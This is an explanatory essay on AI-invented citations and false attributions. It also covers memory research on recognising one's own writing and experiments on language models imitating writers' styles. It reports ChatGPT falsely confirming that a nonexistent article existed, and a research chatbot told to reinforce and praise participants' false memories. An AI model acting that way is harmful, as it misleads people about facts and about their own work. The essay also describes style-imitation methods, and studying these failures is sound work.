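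Even so, their method misses fabricated attributions that pair a real title with the wrong authors, because they looked only for titles that do not exist. In *The fake citation landscape*, Morley describes a published paper that cites a real article on human fat cells but names Gofflot, Chartoire and Vasseur as its authors. Those three did publish together ten years earlier, but on a different subject. The people who wrote the fat-cell article lost the credit for it. Morley works for Grounded AI and has a tool to sell, but anyone can check the example by looking up both articles.

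Denny and colleagues found both kinds of false reference in a single paper. One credited a 2023 article about programming with an AI assistant to three people who had not written it. Another cited "Novice Programming Mistakes: A Large-Scale Replication Study", which does not exist, and listed Andrew Luxton-Reilly, who co-wrote the audit, as an author.

A false reference can also be a damaged version of something the named author really wrote. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, got an alert that a dental journal had cited him. He told Nature he was surprised "that I couldn't recognize my own reference". The title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference placed it in Nature and its DOI did not lead to the preprint. One of the dental paper's authors blamed a corrupted suggestion from a language model, and the journal corrected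 the reference. Cabanac could have accurately denied writing the article as cited, even though he had written the preprint behind it.

Laboratory tests of models find much higher rates of invented references than audits of papers do. Naddaf and Quill describe a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote six literature reviews and fabricated nearly 20% of their 176 references. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* lists a far larger test in which only 40–50% of GPT-4o's references existed. GPT-4o is now old, and newer systems can search the web, which reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. In a more recent test of ten AI-written essays on data and school governance, 9.2% of the references were still invented.

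These percentages describe a model's unchecked output, and none of them is a rate of fabricated attribution. An author or editor may remove a false reference before publication, and some of the invented papers carry invented names, which harms no real author. A test of how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer is even less informative here, because its percentage leaves out every question the model gets right, and most wrong guesses, such as a wrong date, do not credit anybody with a work. To estimate the risk to a given writer, one would have to ask models about that writer's work many times and check every title.

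### An article with 43 citations and no text

Ben Williamson, who studies education at the University of Edinburgh and edits a journal, found that a manuscript submitted in December 2025 cited him for a 2021 article called "Education governance and datafication". Williamson (2026) explains in *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* that he had published in the journal named and worked on every subject in the title, "but I never wrote that". A web search turned up the same title with a different year, a different journal and a co-author, Nelli Piattoeva. She and Williamson have written together, but they did not write this article.

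The article had 43 citations on Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work. Aaron Tay, a librarian who writes about search tools, used it in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* to explain how a nonexistent work can accumulate citations.

According to *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?*, which Digital Humanities Now featured, the reference recombines real authors, journals, dates and keywords in the way language models do. One of the ten essays mentioned above contained an exact copy of the reference's most common version. This shows that a model can produce the reference, but not whether the model assembled it or found it online.

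Next, an author includes the invented reference in a paper and nobody removes it. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. They also followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references into journals, and 85.3% of the invented references remained after peer review and editing.

Google Scholar then tries to match each item in the paper's reference list to a document in its index. When it finds no match, it can create an entry marked [CITATION], with a title and authors but no abstract and usually no link. Real works can have such entries too, including books that exist only in print and some of Tay's own blog posts. But the entry for an invented article looks the same, and its citation count rises with every further paper that cites it. Tay suspects that Google Scholar creates an entry only after several papers have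 cited a work, though he does not know the rule.

Later authors copy the reference from the entry or from someone else's paper. Citing work without reading it is an old habit. Tay cites a 2003 estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury that only about 20% of people who cite a paper have read it. Other indexes, such as OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, don't seem to create entries for unmatched references, but they can match an invented reference to a real paper with a similar title and add it to that paper's citation count.

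Copying also makes invented references harder to count. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as valid if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title. "Education governance and datafication" could pass that test. Their total may therefore leave out the most widely copied inventions, and they report a steep rise since 2024 in titles that exist only as citations.

Not all invented references come from chatbots. Some of the papers citing the Williamson article are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and Tay thinks people may have merged two real works or misremembered one. He also warns that these papers come from very poor sources, so their dates may be wrong. The 2019 date is also doubtful because the two versions that Williamson first found are dated 2021 and 2022, and a paper from 2019 could hardly have cited either.

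An older case is much better evidence. The publisher Elsevier made up a reference, "The art of writing a scientific article" by Van der Geer and two others, to show authors how to format reference lists. *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019) reports that it had more than 500 citations by then, years before ChatGPT. *The mystery of the phantom reference* describes how a researcher took it for unknown work by a former colleague, the psychologist John van de Geer, until he noticed the different spelling.

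### Why citations make a true denial harder to believe

Most people credited with invented articles face far fewer than 43 citations. Ivan Oransky, who co-founded Retraction Watch, faced one. In November 2025 a pharmacy journal published a paper attacking PubPeer, a website where researchers criticise published papers. The paper cited an article Oransky had not written, "A new kind of watchdog is shaking up research", supposedly published in Nature in 2019. Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* (2025) found that five of the paper's 17 references did not appear to exist. For Better Science (2025) quotes the paper's authors as disclosing that they used ChatGPT for "partial language editing", but this does not establish how the references got in.

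Oransky was in a good position to deny it because the reference gave a volume and page of Nature, which anybody could check. *Do you notice anything unusual or potentially problematic with this reference list?* reports that many of the research-integrity experts on the list also said they had not written the works credited to them.

Inside Higher Ed's *Journal submissions riddled with AI-created fake citations* (2026) reports that Charles Hodges and Stephanie Moore, who often write together about online education, learned of a paper invented in their names when a professor asked them for a copy to share with students. The паper was titled "Instructional presence and learner success in synchronous and asynchronous eLearning" and dated 2023. According to Briefly's excerpts from the same story, the reference named a journal in which Moore had published, and its DOI led to an error page. Hodges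 later reviewed a book proposal that listed a competing book, also nonexistent, with the two of them as editors, a publisher and a summary.

Two co-authors can check each other's memory. The busy reporter in the earlier illustration forgot one in four of their own articles. If two such people forget independently, both will forget only one joint article in 16, so a shared denial is much stronger than a single one. (Co-authors who discuss the question first are not fully independent.)

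A long list of citations can still outweigh such a denial for a stranger, because each one seems to come from a separate person who has seen the article. Suppose a reader thinks each citation is twice as likely if the article is real. Ten independent citations would then multiply the odds that it exists by $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, which outweighs a denial that the reader considers 100 times likelier if the article is invented. But nine of the ten authors may have copied the reference from the first, which Google Scholar's count would not show. In that case their citations add no evidence, so the correct factor is 2 and the denial easily outweighs the citations.

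A named author who denies writing the article may seem forgetful, or seem to be disowning work that has become embarrassing. The best reply is to ask for the text. If 43 papers cite an article and none of their authors can supply a copy, the citations are poor evidence that anyone has read it. When the reference is specific enough, checking the journal issue can settle the matter. Retraction Watch reports that Jessica Waite, a hospital librarian in Sheffield, checked the issues for two references that a colleague could not find, and found different articles where the cited ones should have been. She then searched for the rest of the paper's references, and 12 of the 14 did not exist.

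Software that looks only for mentions of an article can, like a hurried reader, mistake a citation for evidence that the article exists. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.2 Instant, to find the Williamson article. It answered that the article existed and gave as its source a web page that only cited it. A paid version with more time to reason sometimes recognised the article as fake, when its search found a post on Bluesky in which the supposed authors had disowned it.

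## Memory experiments on what people think they wrote

Guillaume Cabanac did not recognise a garbled reference to his own preprint, while the Guardian reporter thought an invented article might be real. The rarer these opposite mistakes are, the more reliable a person's denial of authorship is. Psychologists have studied both mistakes for decades, mostly with word lists, puzzles and brief ideas, and recently with chatbots.

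### How people work out where a memory came from

Source memory is memory of where something came from, as distinct from memory of the thing itself. Someone can remember a joke perfectly and still tell it to the person they heard it from. In *Source Monitoring*, Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) set out the source monitoring framework, now the standard account of such mistakes. According to this account, people infer a memory's source from what the memory is like, usually instantly and without noticing, because the memory carries no label that records it.

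In an encyclopedia entry of the same name, Johnson and Mitchell explain which clues people use to tell what they saw from what they imagined. Memories of things they saw tend to contain more visual detail and more information about time and place, while memories of things they imagined contain more traces of the effort of imagining. A reporter who really wrote an article might remember the interview behind it, or an argument with an editor about the first paragraph. After ten years, the reporter may have forgotten those details and know only that the title seems vaguely familiar and that they were covering housing at the time.

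People can also reason more slowly, and tend to do so when a mistake would be serious. In Johnson and Mitchell's example, someone clearly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, then recalls that Frank was out of town that week. Josh Blackman did something similar when he reasoned that he had never published in the journal the student cited.

When people cannot remember the details, they rely on plausibility. *Source memory for advertisements* describes how someone who forgets where they read a statement may attribute it to a left-wing newspaper because it fits the paper's politics. This usually works, because left-wing statements appear more often in left-wing newspapers. It works badly when a writer is judging whether they wrote a title that a language model invented, because the model generates the title from the same associations between writer and subject that the writer uses to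 judge it.

### Why an invented title can feel familiar

In experiments from the 1950s and 1960s, people who heard words such as "thread", "haystack" and "sharp" often remembered "needle", which nobody had read out. Johnson and Mitchell attribute this to people thinking of a needle while listening and later mistaking the thought for something they had heard. In a later experiment, people who heard that a man dropped a delicate glass pitcher on the floor often remembered hearing that he broke it.

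A reporter who has written about rents, evictions and landlords is in much the same position when shown an invented headline about a housing shortage. The reporter has often thought about housing shortages and may even have considered writing that article. The headline feels familiar because the reporter knows the subject, not because they remember the article.

Expectations can also keep people from remembering things that really happened. Johnson and Mitchell describe people who waited briefly in an office and later remembered seeing books, although there were none, but failed to remember a skull that was in the room. By the same logic, a writer would be most likely to accept an invented work on their usual subject and most likely to deny writing a real one that was out of character, such as a travel piece by a tax reporter.

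Titles are especially easy to get wrong. According to one theory of false memory, summarised in *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects*, people store the exact details of an experience separately from its general meaning, and the details fade faster. A title is an exact detail, so a writer may remember the meaning of ten articles on a subject long after forgetting their titles. An invented title can fit that meaning as well as the real ones do. Newspaper reporters often do not write their own headlines, so some never knew the titles well.

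### A test with sentences people had never seen

Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Memory Gap*, put people in a position similar to a named author's. They gave 184 adults, recruited online in the United States and the United Kingdom, eight problems each, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. For each problem, participants came up with five ideas of one to three keywords each, then expanded every idea into a sentence. They had to use a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. In those cases they pasted in its text and could delete parts of it but not type their own. For the other half, the software locked the chatbot and blocked pasting.

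About a week later, the participants saw their own 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never seen. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that there would be a memory test. For each sentence, participants said whether they remembered working on it. If they did, they also said whether they had come up with the idea and the wording alone or with AI support, and how sure they were of each answer.

| Idea | Sentence | Remembered working on it | Right about source of idea | Right about source of sentence | Confidence about idea (0–100) |
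|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Alone | 97.6% | 92.4% | 91.5% | 85.2 |
| Chatbot | Alone | 97.3% | 37.7% | 79.0% | 80.0 |
| Alone | Chatbot | 94.7% | 64.0% | 80.0% | 80.3 |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 87.9% | 79.3% | 89.2% | 78.9 |

These figures are a statistical model's estimates for a typical participant. The raw average for remembering one's own sentences was lower, at 86.9% across all participants and all four conditions.

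People seldom forgot a sentence if both the idea and the words were theirs, but they forgot about one in eight when the chatbot had supplied both. If this holds outside the laboratory, writers who draft with AI will forget more of their real work, and their saying "I do not remember it" will be weaker evidence that they didn't write something. The lowest figure in the table is for ideas that the chatbot supplied and participants wrote up themselves. Participants identified the source of these ideas correctly only 38% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss. Apparently the work of writing the sentence made the idea feel like their own.

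The 20 unseen sentences matter most here, because a participant reading one was in roughly the position of a named author looking at an invented work. Participants claimed to remember working on 26.6% of these sentences, an error memory researchers call a false alarm. The rate was 39.2% for sentences about problems they had worked on and 18.2% for sentences about new problems.

A familiar subject roughly doubled the false alarms, as the source monitoring framework would predict. But the two sets of sentences also differed in style. Each sentence about a familiar problem contained an invented name, such as "AquaClean" for a genetically modified kelp that collects microplastics, so that it would not match the participant's own writing by chance. The sentences about new problems proposed obvious solutions. Odd names should make a sentence easier to reject, so the effect of a familiar subject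 may be larger than measured here.

However, "I worked on this" is a weaker claim than "I wrote this". Participants who gave a false alarm could still say that the chatbot had helped with the sentence, and a few of them took brand names as a sign of AI. Zindulka and colleagues estimate that people who had forgotten where a sentence's wording came from guessed "with AI support" 60% of the time, and they assume the same tendency for unseen sentences. If that is right, participants claimed to have written the sentence on their own in about 40% of the false alarms, which is around 16% of the unseen sentences on familiar problems and 7% of those on new ones.

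Participants also overestimated how many answers they had got right, by an average of 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. For ideas they had taken from the chatbot and written up themselves, their average confidence was 80 out of 100, although most of their answers were wrong, and they were hardly more confident when they were right. When they had done everything themselves, they were about 11 points more confident in correct answers than in wrong ones. A writer's certainty is therefore better evidence if no AI was involved in their work.

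The raw rates also give a rough indication that people's denials were better evidence than their claims in this experiment. Participants failed to remember 13.1% of the sentences they had worked on, and correctly rejected 60.8% of the unseen sentences about familiar problems. They were thus about 4.6 times as likely to deny working on an unseen sentence as on a real one, but only about 2.2 times as likely to claim a real sentence as an unseen one.

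### Taking ideas and giving them away

Long before chatbots, psychologists were studying how people come to claim other people's ideas as their own, which they call cryptomnesia or unconscious plagiarism. In the best-known experiment, by Alan Brown and Dana Murphy in 1989, groups of four students took turns naming examples of a category, such as fruit. Each student then tried to recall only their own examples, and finally to think of some that nobody had mentioned.

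The Marginalian's *The Psychology of Cryptomnesia* (2014) quotes experimental results from a book by the psychologist Ronald Kellogg. In them, 75% of the students included at least one plagiarised item when recalling their own examples, and 70% did so when asked for new ones. Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018) gives a rate of 3 to 9% for the same experiments. The figures are compatible if the lower one is a percentage of answers and the higher one is a percentage of people. Someone who gives 20 answers, each with a 6% chance of being somebody else's, has about a 71% chance of plagiarising at least once.

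Even the lower rate may be too high. Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016), in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, point out that Brown and Murphy required students to recall as many examples as they had originally given. Students who couldn't remember that many may have filled the remaining lines with guesses or with words they knew were someone else's.

The rate also depends on the task. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), people took turns with a "computer partner" to find words in puzzles, and they plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's students had. *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall* reports that when people had thought of ways to improve earlier ideas, they were twice as likely a week later to include someone else's idea among their own. The same mistake might affect editors and co-authors, who spend much of their time improving other people's text.

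Brown and Murphy asked students only for their own ideas, so they could not detect the opposite mistake of crediting one's own idea to somebody else. For a named author, that mistake would be a false denial. Hollins and colleagues looked for both mistakes. In one of their experiments, people worked in pairs to name examples of categories, and later wrote down everything they remembered in two columns, one for their own answers and one for their partner's. After a day, they put 6.3% of their own answers in the partner's column and 9.4% of the partner's answers in their own. After a week, the figures were 17.2% and 22.1%. The experiment had only 19 people, and the difference between the two kinds of mistake was too small to be sure of, but both clearly became more common with time.

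Hollins and colleagues knew of no reported case of an artist or writer accidentally crediting their own work to someone else. Cabanac came close to doing so, though the reference was garbled, which partly excuses him.

When people wrongly recognise something new, they usually credit it to another person, which psychologists call the "it-had-to-be-you" effect. *If I had said it I would have remembered it* explains that this is probably because people expect to remember what they produced themselves better than what they only heard. It describes an earlier experiment in which participants heard some words and said others aloud. When they later mistook a new word for an old one, they tended to think they had heard it rather than said it.

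The same expectation can help people reject something altogether. *When False Recognition Meets Metacognition* explains that if someone would expect to remember an item vividly but doesn't, that is evidence that the item is new. This is the reasoning behind a novelist's flat denial, but it is weaker for a busy reporter, who would not expect to remember every article vividly.

The "it-had-to-be-you" effect should make named authors less likely to claim invented work, because a vaguely familiar title would seem like something they had read. This protection is probably weaker than in the experiments, though, because an invented article already has the author's name on it, while the people in the experiments had to work out for themselves who had produced each word.

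### Accepting a false record

Choice blindness experiments test how people respond to a false record of something they did. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they gave reasons for a choice they had not made, sometimes mentioning features that only the rejected face had.

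In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people to mark on a form how far they agreed with a series of moral statements. The researchers then secretly reversed the meaning of two of the statements. When participants read out and explained their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view.

This deception was stronger than the kind most people credited with invented works face, because the participants had just filled in the form themselves and could see their own marks on it. An invented reference includes nothing in the supposed author's handwriting. The experiments are more relevant to false quotations, since someone who reads a quotation attributed to them in a reputable newspaper may start defending the opinion before asking whether they ever expressed it.

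Researchers have persuaded people that they remember whole events that never happened. In the "lost in the mall" experiment, they told participants that relatives had described several events from the participants' childhoods. One of these, about getting lost in a shopping mall, was invented. About 25% of participants in the original study reported a false memory of it. In a larger replication, 35% did, according to Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*.

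Shaw and Porter (2015), in *Constructing Rich False Memories of Committing Crime*, reported a far higher rate. After three suggestive interviews, they classified 70% of the students in the crime condition as having a false memory of committing a crime in their teens. Wade, Garry and Pezdek (2018) argued that many of these students had come to believe the event happened, or had speculated about how it might have happened, without remembering it. When Wade and her colleagues applied a stricter coding scheme to the same data, the rate fell to between 26% and 30%.

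That scheme came from Scoboria and colleagues, who had applied one set of rules to transcripts from eight published studies with 423 participants. Chan and colleagues report that Scoboria's team found that 30.4% of the participants had a false memory and a further 23% accepted the event to some degree. The rate of false memories rose to 46.1% when the suggestion contained details about the participant's own life, the researchers asked the participant to imagine the event, and they showed no photograph of it.

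The stricter count is the better measure of false memory, but a named author could wrongly believe they wrote an article without having any memory of writing it. They might conclude that they must have written it because it has their name on it and they were covering that subject. A correction might then never appear. The Guardian reporter came close to this position.

A named author who tries hard to remember writing an article may form a false memory of it. Imagining an event was one of the conditions linked to the highest rate of false memories, and picturing oneself writing the article at an old desk is similar. It is safer to look for evidence before trying to remember.

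### False memories from chatbots

Chan and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could create false memories of a recent event. They showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute video of an armed robbery and then asked most of them 25 questions about it, five of which were misleading. One of these was about a security camera at the place where the robbers "dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. Some participants answered in a survey, some to a chatbot with a fixed script, and some to a chatbot that used a language model to respond to their answers. A control group skipped the questions. Everyone then took a memory test.

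People in the control group gave an average of 0.54 false answers about the five details. The average was 1.08 for people who took the survey, 1.34 for those who talked to the scripted chatbot and 1.82 for those who talked to the language model. A week later, the language model group's average had barely changed, at 1.84, while the control group's had risen to 1.02. The language model group was still more confident in its false memories than the control group was.

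The researchers had instructed the language model to agree with participants and reinforce their answers. When someone wrongly confirmed the detail about the camera, the chatbot praised them and added that the footage might show the robbers' vehicle. A named author could get a similar response by asking a chatbot about an article that it, or another chatbot, had invented. The chatbot may confirm that the article exists, as ChatGPT did when Aaron Tay asked about the one attributed to Ben Williamson, and may add a summary. The author could then mistake any of the added details for a memory.

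Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, gave 180 people a news article, followed by either an AI-written summary of it or a discussion about it with a chatbot. The AI was accurate in some versions and mixed in false details in others. Hedrih (2026) explains in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* that the people who talked to the misleading chatbot had the most false memories and the fewest correct ones. The misleading summary produced slightly more false memories than the control condition, but the difference could have been due to chance. With 36 people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

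Reading an invented title is more like the summary condition, so the risk from a single exposure may be modest. But the exposure can have a delayed effect if the person forgets where the title came from. Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *Who—or What—Told You?*, showed 101 people trivia statements on mock-ups of six websites, three AI-written and three human-written. Participants were good at telling old statements from new ones, but their estimated chance of remembering that a statement came from an AI-written site was zero, compared with 12% for human-written sites. They remembered the individual websites almost as badly, so they may have paid no attention to sources.

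A writer who once saw an invented title in a chatbot's answer could recognise it a year later without remembering why. That familiarity would then feel like evidence that they wrote the work, even though it came from the chatbot's answer.

### From the laboratory to a writer's own work

None of these experiments presented professional writers with invented works attributed to them. Zindulka and colleagues come closest, but their 39% false alarm rate is for sentences on familiar problems and is not an estimate of how often writers would accept an invented article.

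Some differences suggest that writers would do better than the participants. The participants produced 40 short sentences in about 75 minutes, on subjects chosen for them, and little depended on whether they recognised their sentences. A journalist may spend weeks on an article and remember the people interviewed for it. Two thirds of the sentences in the test were the participants' own, which gave them a reason to say "yes" when in doubt. Writers can also look things up before answering, while the participants had only their memory.

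Other differences point the opposite way. The participants had a week to forget, whereas the Guardian reporter had to think back several years. Nobody told the participants that the unseen sentences were theirs, but a named author often hears about an invented work from someone who assumes it is real. In the experiments on implanted memories, researchers did tell participants that the invented events were real, but those events were set in childhood, and most people have few clear memories from that time that could contradict them.

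Researchers could easily test writers directly by mixing titles from a writer's archive with titles invented by a language model, asking which ones the writer remembers, and comparing the answers with the archive. The list would have to include old and minor works, because using only the best-known pieces would overstate how well the writer remembers. The test would measure how often writers forget real work and how often they accept invented work.

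### Combining memory with an archive search

Without those measurements, the value of a denial depends on assumed numbers, as in the earlier illustration of the busy reporter. The following example, also with made-up probabilities, adds an archive search. Suppose the odds that a person wrote a given work are even to begin with. If they wrote it, there is a 0.3 chance that they will say "I do not remember it". If they did not, the chance is 0.9. The person then says exactly that. The odds against authorship become

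$$\frac{0.9}{0.3} = 3 \text{ to } 1,$$

so there is still a 25% chance that the person wrote it.

Suppose somebody then searches the archive and finds nothing. Such a search would fail 2% of the time if the person wrote the work, and always if the work does not exist, so the failure multiplies the odds against authorship by $1/0.02 = 50$. If the search and the memory are independent, those odds rise from 3 to 1 to $3 \times 50 = 150$ to 1, and the chance that the person wrote the work is about 0.7%.

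Most of that certainty comes from the archive search. If invented works were as easy to "remember" as the unseen sentences on familiar problems in Zindulka and colleagues' experiment, the 0.9 would fall to about 0.61. Memory alone would then give odds of about 2 to 1, but the combined odds with the archive search would still be about 100 to 1.

The archive has to be nearly complete for this to work. Let $c$ be the share of the person's work that the archive contains, and suppose that a search still misses 2% of what is there. If the person wrote the work, the chance of a failed search is

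$$1 - 0.98c.$$

| Share of work in the archive | Chance of a failed search if the person wrote it | Odds against authorship, with memory | Chance that the person wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.02 | 150 to 1 | 0.7% |
| 90% | 0.118 | 25 to 1 | 3.8% |
| 50% | 0.51 | 5.9 to 1 | 14.5% |
| 0% | 1 | 3 to 1 | 25% |

Losing a tenth of the archive cuts the odds to about a sixth. The Guardian was probably near the top row. A freelancer who wrote for several defunct magazines may be closer to the third row.

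The two signs are also unlikely to be fully independent. A short piece for a local newspaper in the 1990s is easier to forget than a cover story and more likely to be missing from a database. If a search misses 10% of the works a person has forgotten, instead of 2%, a failed search multiplies the odds by 10, and the combined odds fall from 150:1 to 30:1. Someone checking a denial should therefore ask how well the archive covers the person's minor and early work, not only their work in general.

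The same numbers apply to a person who wrongly says "yes, I remember writing that". They would give this answer with probability 0.7 if they had written the work and 0.1 if they had not, so it gives odds of 7 to 1 in favour of authorship. A failed search of the complete archive outweighs the answer and leaves odds of about 7 to 1 against. A failed search of the 90% archive leaves odds of only about 1.2 to 1 against, so neither the person's memory nor the search settles the question.

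## Imitation experiments on recognising a writer

When memory and an archive search don't show who wrote a text, the writing may. Barrett and Kelchen both cited wording as a reason for disowning their false quotations, and people who know a writer's work well often think they could spot a fake. Researchers have tested this by having language models imitate real writers and having people or software judge the results.

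### Picking out Daniel Dennett

In an early test, reported in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned, or further trained, OpenAI's GPT-3 on the writings of Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher of mind. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, and collected four answers per question from the model without selecting the best ones. Participants saw all five answers to a question and tried to pick Dennett's, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

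The 25 experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time, while the researchers had expected 80%. A group of 302 philosophy blog readers did about as well as the experts, and 98 ordinary participants did little better than chance. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own.

An expert's choice still raised the chance that an answer was genuine from one in five to about one in two. But the experts knew that exactly one of the five answers was real, and they could compare them. Someone judging a single disputed passage has neither advantage. Later models also write much better than GPT-3.

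### How stylometry works and how much text it needs

Software can detect writing habits that readers overlook. Stylometry compares texts statistically by how often they use particular words and phrases. Common words such as "the", "of" and "but" are especially useful because their frequency depends less on the subject than that of nouns does. An analyst compares the disputed text with work the person certainly wrote and, ideally, with similar work by other people.

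Suppose that "but" makes up 1% of one writer's words and 1.5% of another's. In 10,000 words the first writer should use it about 100 times and the second about 150 times. Chance typically shifts such counts by only 10 or 12, so the two writers are easy to tell apart. In a two-sentence quotation of 30 words, neither writer is likely to use "but" at all. If each word is independent of the others, the chances of its absence are

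$$0.99^{30} \approx 0.74 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.985^{30} \approx 0.64,$$

so a quotation without "but" is only about 1.2 times as likely to come from the first writer. Software can combine hundreds of such clues, but a short quotation contains few of them. A title is worse still, since it may have only eight words and the subject dictates most of those.

Many newer systems use a neural network to turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its style. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, measured how far apart two such lists $a$ and $b$ are by their cosine distance,

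$$1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},$$

which is zero when the lists point in the same direction. They tested this on Amazon product reviews of about 700 words. Two reviews by one person were 0.197 apart on average, and two by different people 0.371. The best dividing line was 0.265, though some pairs fell on the wrong side of it.

Chatbots can sometimes identify a writer from much less. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, Kelsey Piper describes giving Claude Opus 4.7 an unpublished 125-word passage of her own, which it correctly attributed to her. ChatGPT and Gemini each named a different writer. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) quotes a similar test by the columnist Megan McArdle, in which Claude needed 124 words of a eulogy but 1,441 words of another text to identify her. Piper and McArdle are well known, have a great deal of work online, and gave the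 model text they had really written. Claude would probably also name Piper if given a good imitation of her writing.

### Why imitation experiments disagree

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared human and AI imitations of 50 acclaimed authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. They recruited 28 writers from leading American postgraduate writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in these authors' styles. Three language models got the same instructions, with 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and details of what the passage should contain. Readers then saw a real passage by the author beside one human and one AI imitation, and chose the imitation that better captured the style.

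The trained writers, who also served as readers, chose the AI version about 29% of the time, and college-educated general readers chose it about half the time. (Both figures are converted from the paper's odds ratios.) The researchers then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o separately on the complete works of 30 living authors, leaving out the passages the human writers had imitated. After fine-tuning, the trained writers chose the AI version 74% of the time and the general readers 80%. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), a companion paper, also reports that fine-tuning reversed the experts' preference for human writing.

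However, the experiment compared the AI's imitations with other imitations, not with the authors' own writing. Lit Hub's *When AI Tries to Sound Like Us* says that students preferred the AI imitations to the writers' own work or could not tell them apart, but the published experiment did not make that comparison. A model can imitate Atwood better than a talented student does and still not fool someone who knows her work.

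Models are much worse at imitating some ordinary writers. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) gave models five writing samples and a summary of a sixth text for each of 400 people, and asked them to write the sixth text in that person's style. Software then compared each imitation with the real text and judged whether the same person had written both. The software was right 88 to 91% of the time on genuine texts, which averaged between 309 and 584 words.

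Only 17 to 21% of the blog imitations passed, compared with about 95 to 97% of the imitated news articles and emails. The news imitations probably passed mainly because of their subject, not because the models had learned the reporters' styles. The software compared each one with an article that had the same content, and about 93 to 94% passed even when the models had seen no samples of the reporter's writing. An invented article on a reporter's usual subject might therefore match that reporter's real work without any attempt at imitation.

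Gupta and Ishihara removed this advantage by asking for a review of a different kind of product from those in the samples. They gave six models available in January 2026 three reviews by each of 100 people, about 2,100 words per person. Reviews from five of the models passed as the person's own in 0 to 3% of cases. For each of the five, the reviews were on average further from the person's style than a stranger's review typically was, though the difference was tiny for Claude Opus. The models' usual style apparently influenced the reviews more than the samples did.

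The sixth model, Gemini 3 Pro, passed 32.5% of the time, largely by copying. With the simpler of two prompts, its reviews contained 743 exact matches with sentences in the samples. The people's own reviews had only 58 such matches with each other. A second prompt with a strong instruction against copying made little difference. Copying makes a forgery easier to expose, because a search of the person's real work will find the copied sentences. It could also mislead the named author, who might correctly remember writing one sentence and then accept the rest.

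| Writers imitated | What the model had | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Dennett | Training on Dennett's writings | Experts choosing from five answers | Experts chose a machine answer 49% of the time |
| 50 literary authors | 20 excerpts and a style description | Trained writers | Preferred to a human imitation 29% of the time |
| 30 of those authors | Training on their complete works | Trained writers | Preferred to a human imitation 74% of the time |
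| Bloggers | Five samples | Software | 17–21% passed as the blogger's |
| News reporters | Five samples | Software | 95–97% passed as the reporter's |
| Amazon reviewers | Three reviews | Software | 0–3% passed for five models, 32.5% for one |

The results in the table measure different things, but much of the disagreement comes from whether the model was fine-tuned or only given writing samples in a prompt. Chakrabarty and colleagues tried both methods on the same kind of task, and fine-tuning changed trained writers' preference from strongly against the AI's writing to strongly for it. A prompted model still writes largely in its own way. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, and in this experiment it removed many of the clichés that had made the AI's writing recognisable.

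The amount of available writing seems to matter mainly because fine-tuning needs a lot of it. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, increasing the number of samples from two to ten hardly helped. Chakrabarty and colleagues found no link between how much an author had written and the quality of the imitation, but every author they studied had published books, and a typical book has 50,000 to 80,000 words. Neither team fine-tuned a model on a small collection such as twenty newspaper articles, so it is unclear how well a model could imitate a writer with a modest archive.

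Text length probably explains less, since nearly all of these imitations were a few hundred words long. Length would matter more for a forged book, because a model would have to keep up the imitation for much longer. Chakrabarty and colleagues chose short passages partly because the models could not yet write a coherent long narrative on their own.

General readers had no preference between the prompted AI imitations and the human ones, but trained writers clearly did. An imitation that fails a software test may therefore still convince most of the public. Software can also fail. Gupta and Ishihara cite one study in which elaborate attacks succeeded up to 78% of the time, although in another, imitations made with simple prompts did not get past established authorship tests.

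They also found that people with a consistent style were easier to imitate for five of the six models, while an unusual style made no reliable difference. Writers who vary their style are harder to copy, but it is also harder to show by stylometry that they didn't write a fake, because their genuine works differ so much from each other.

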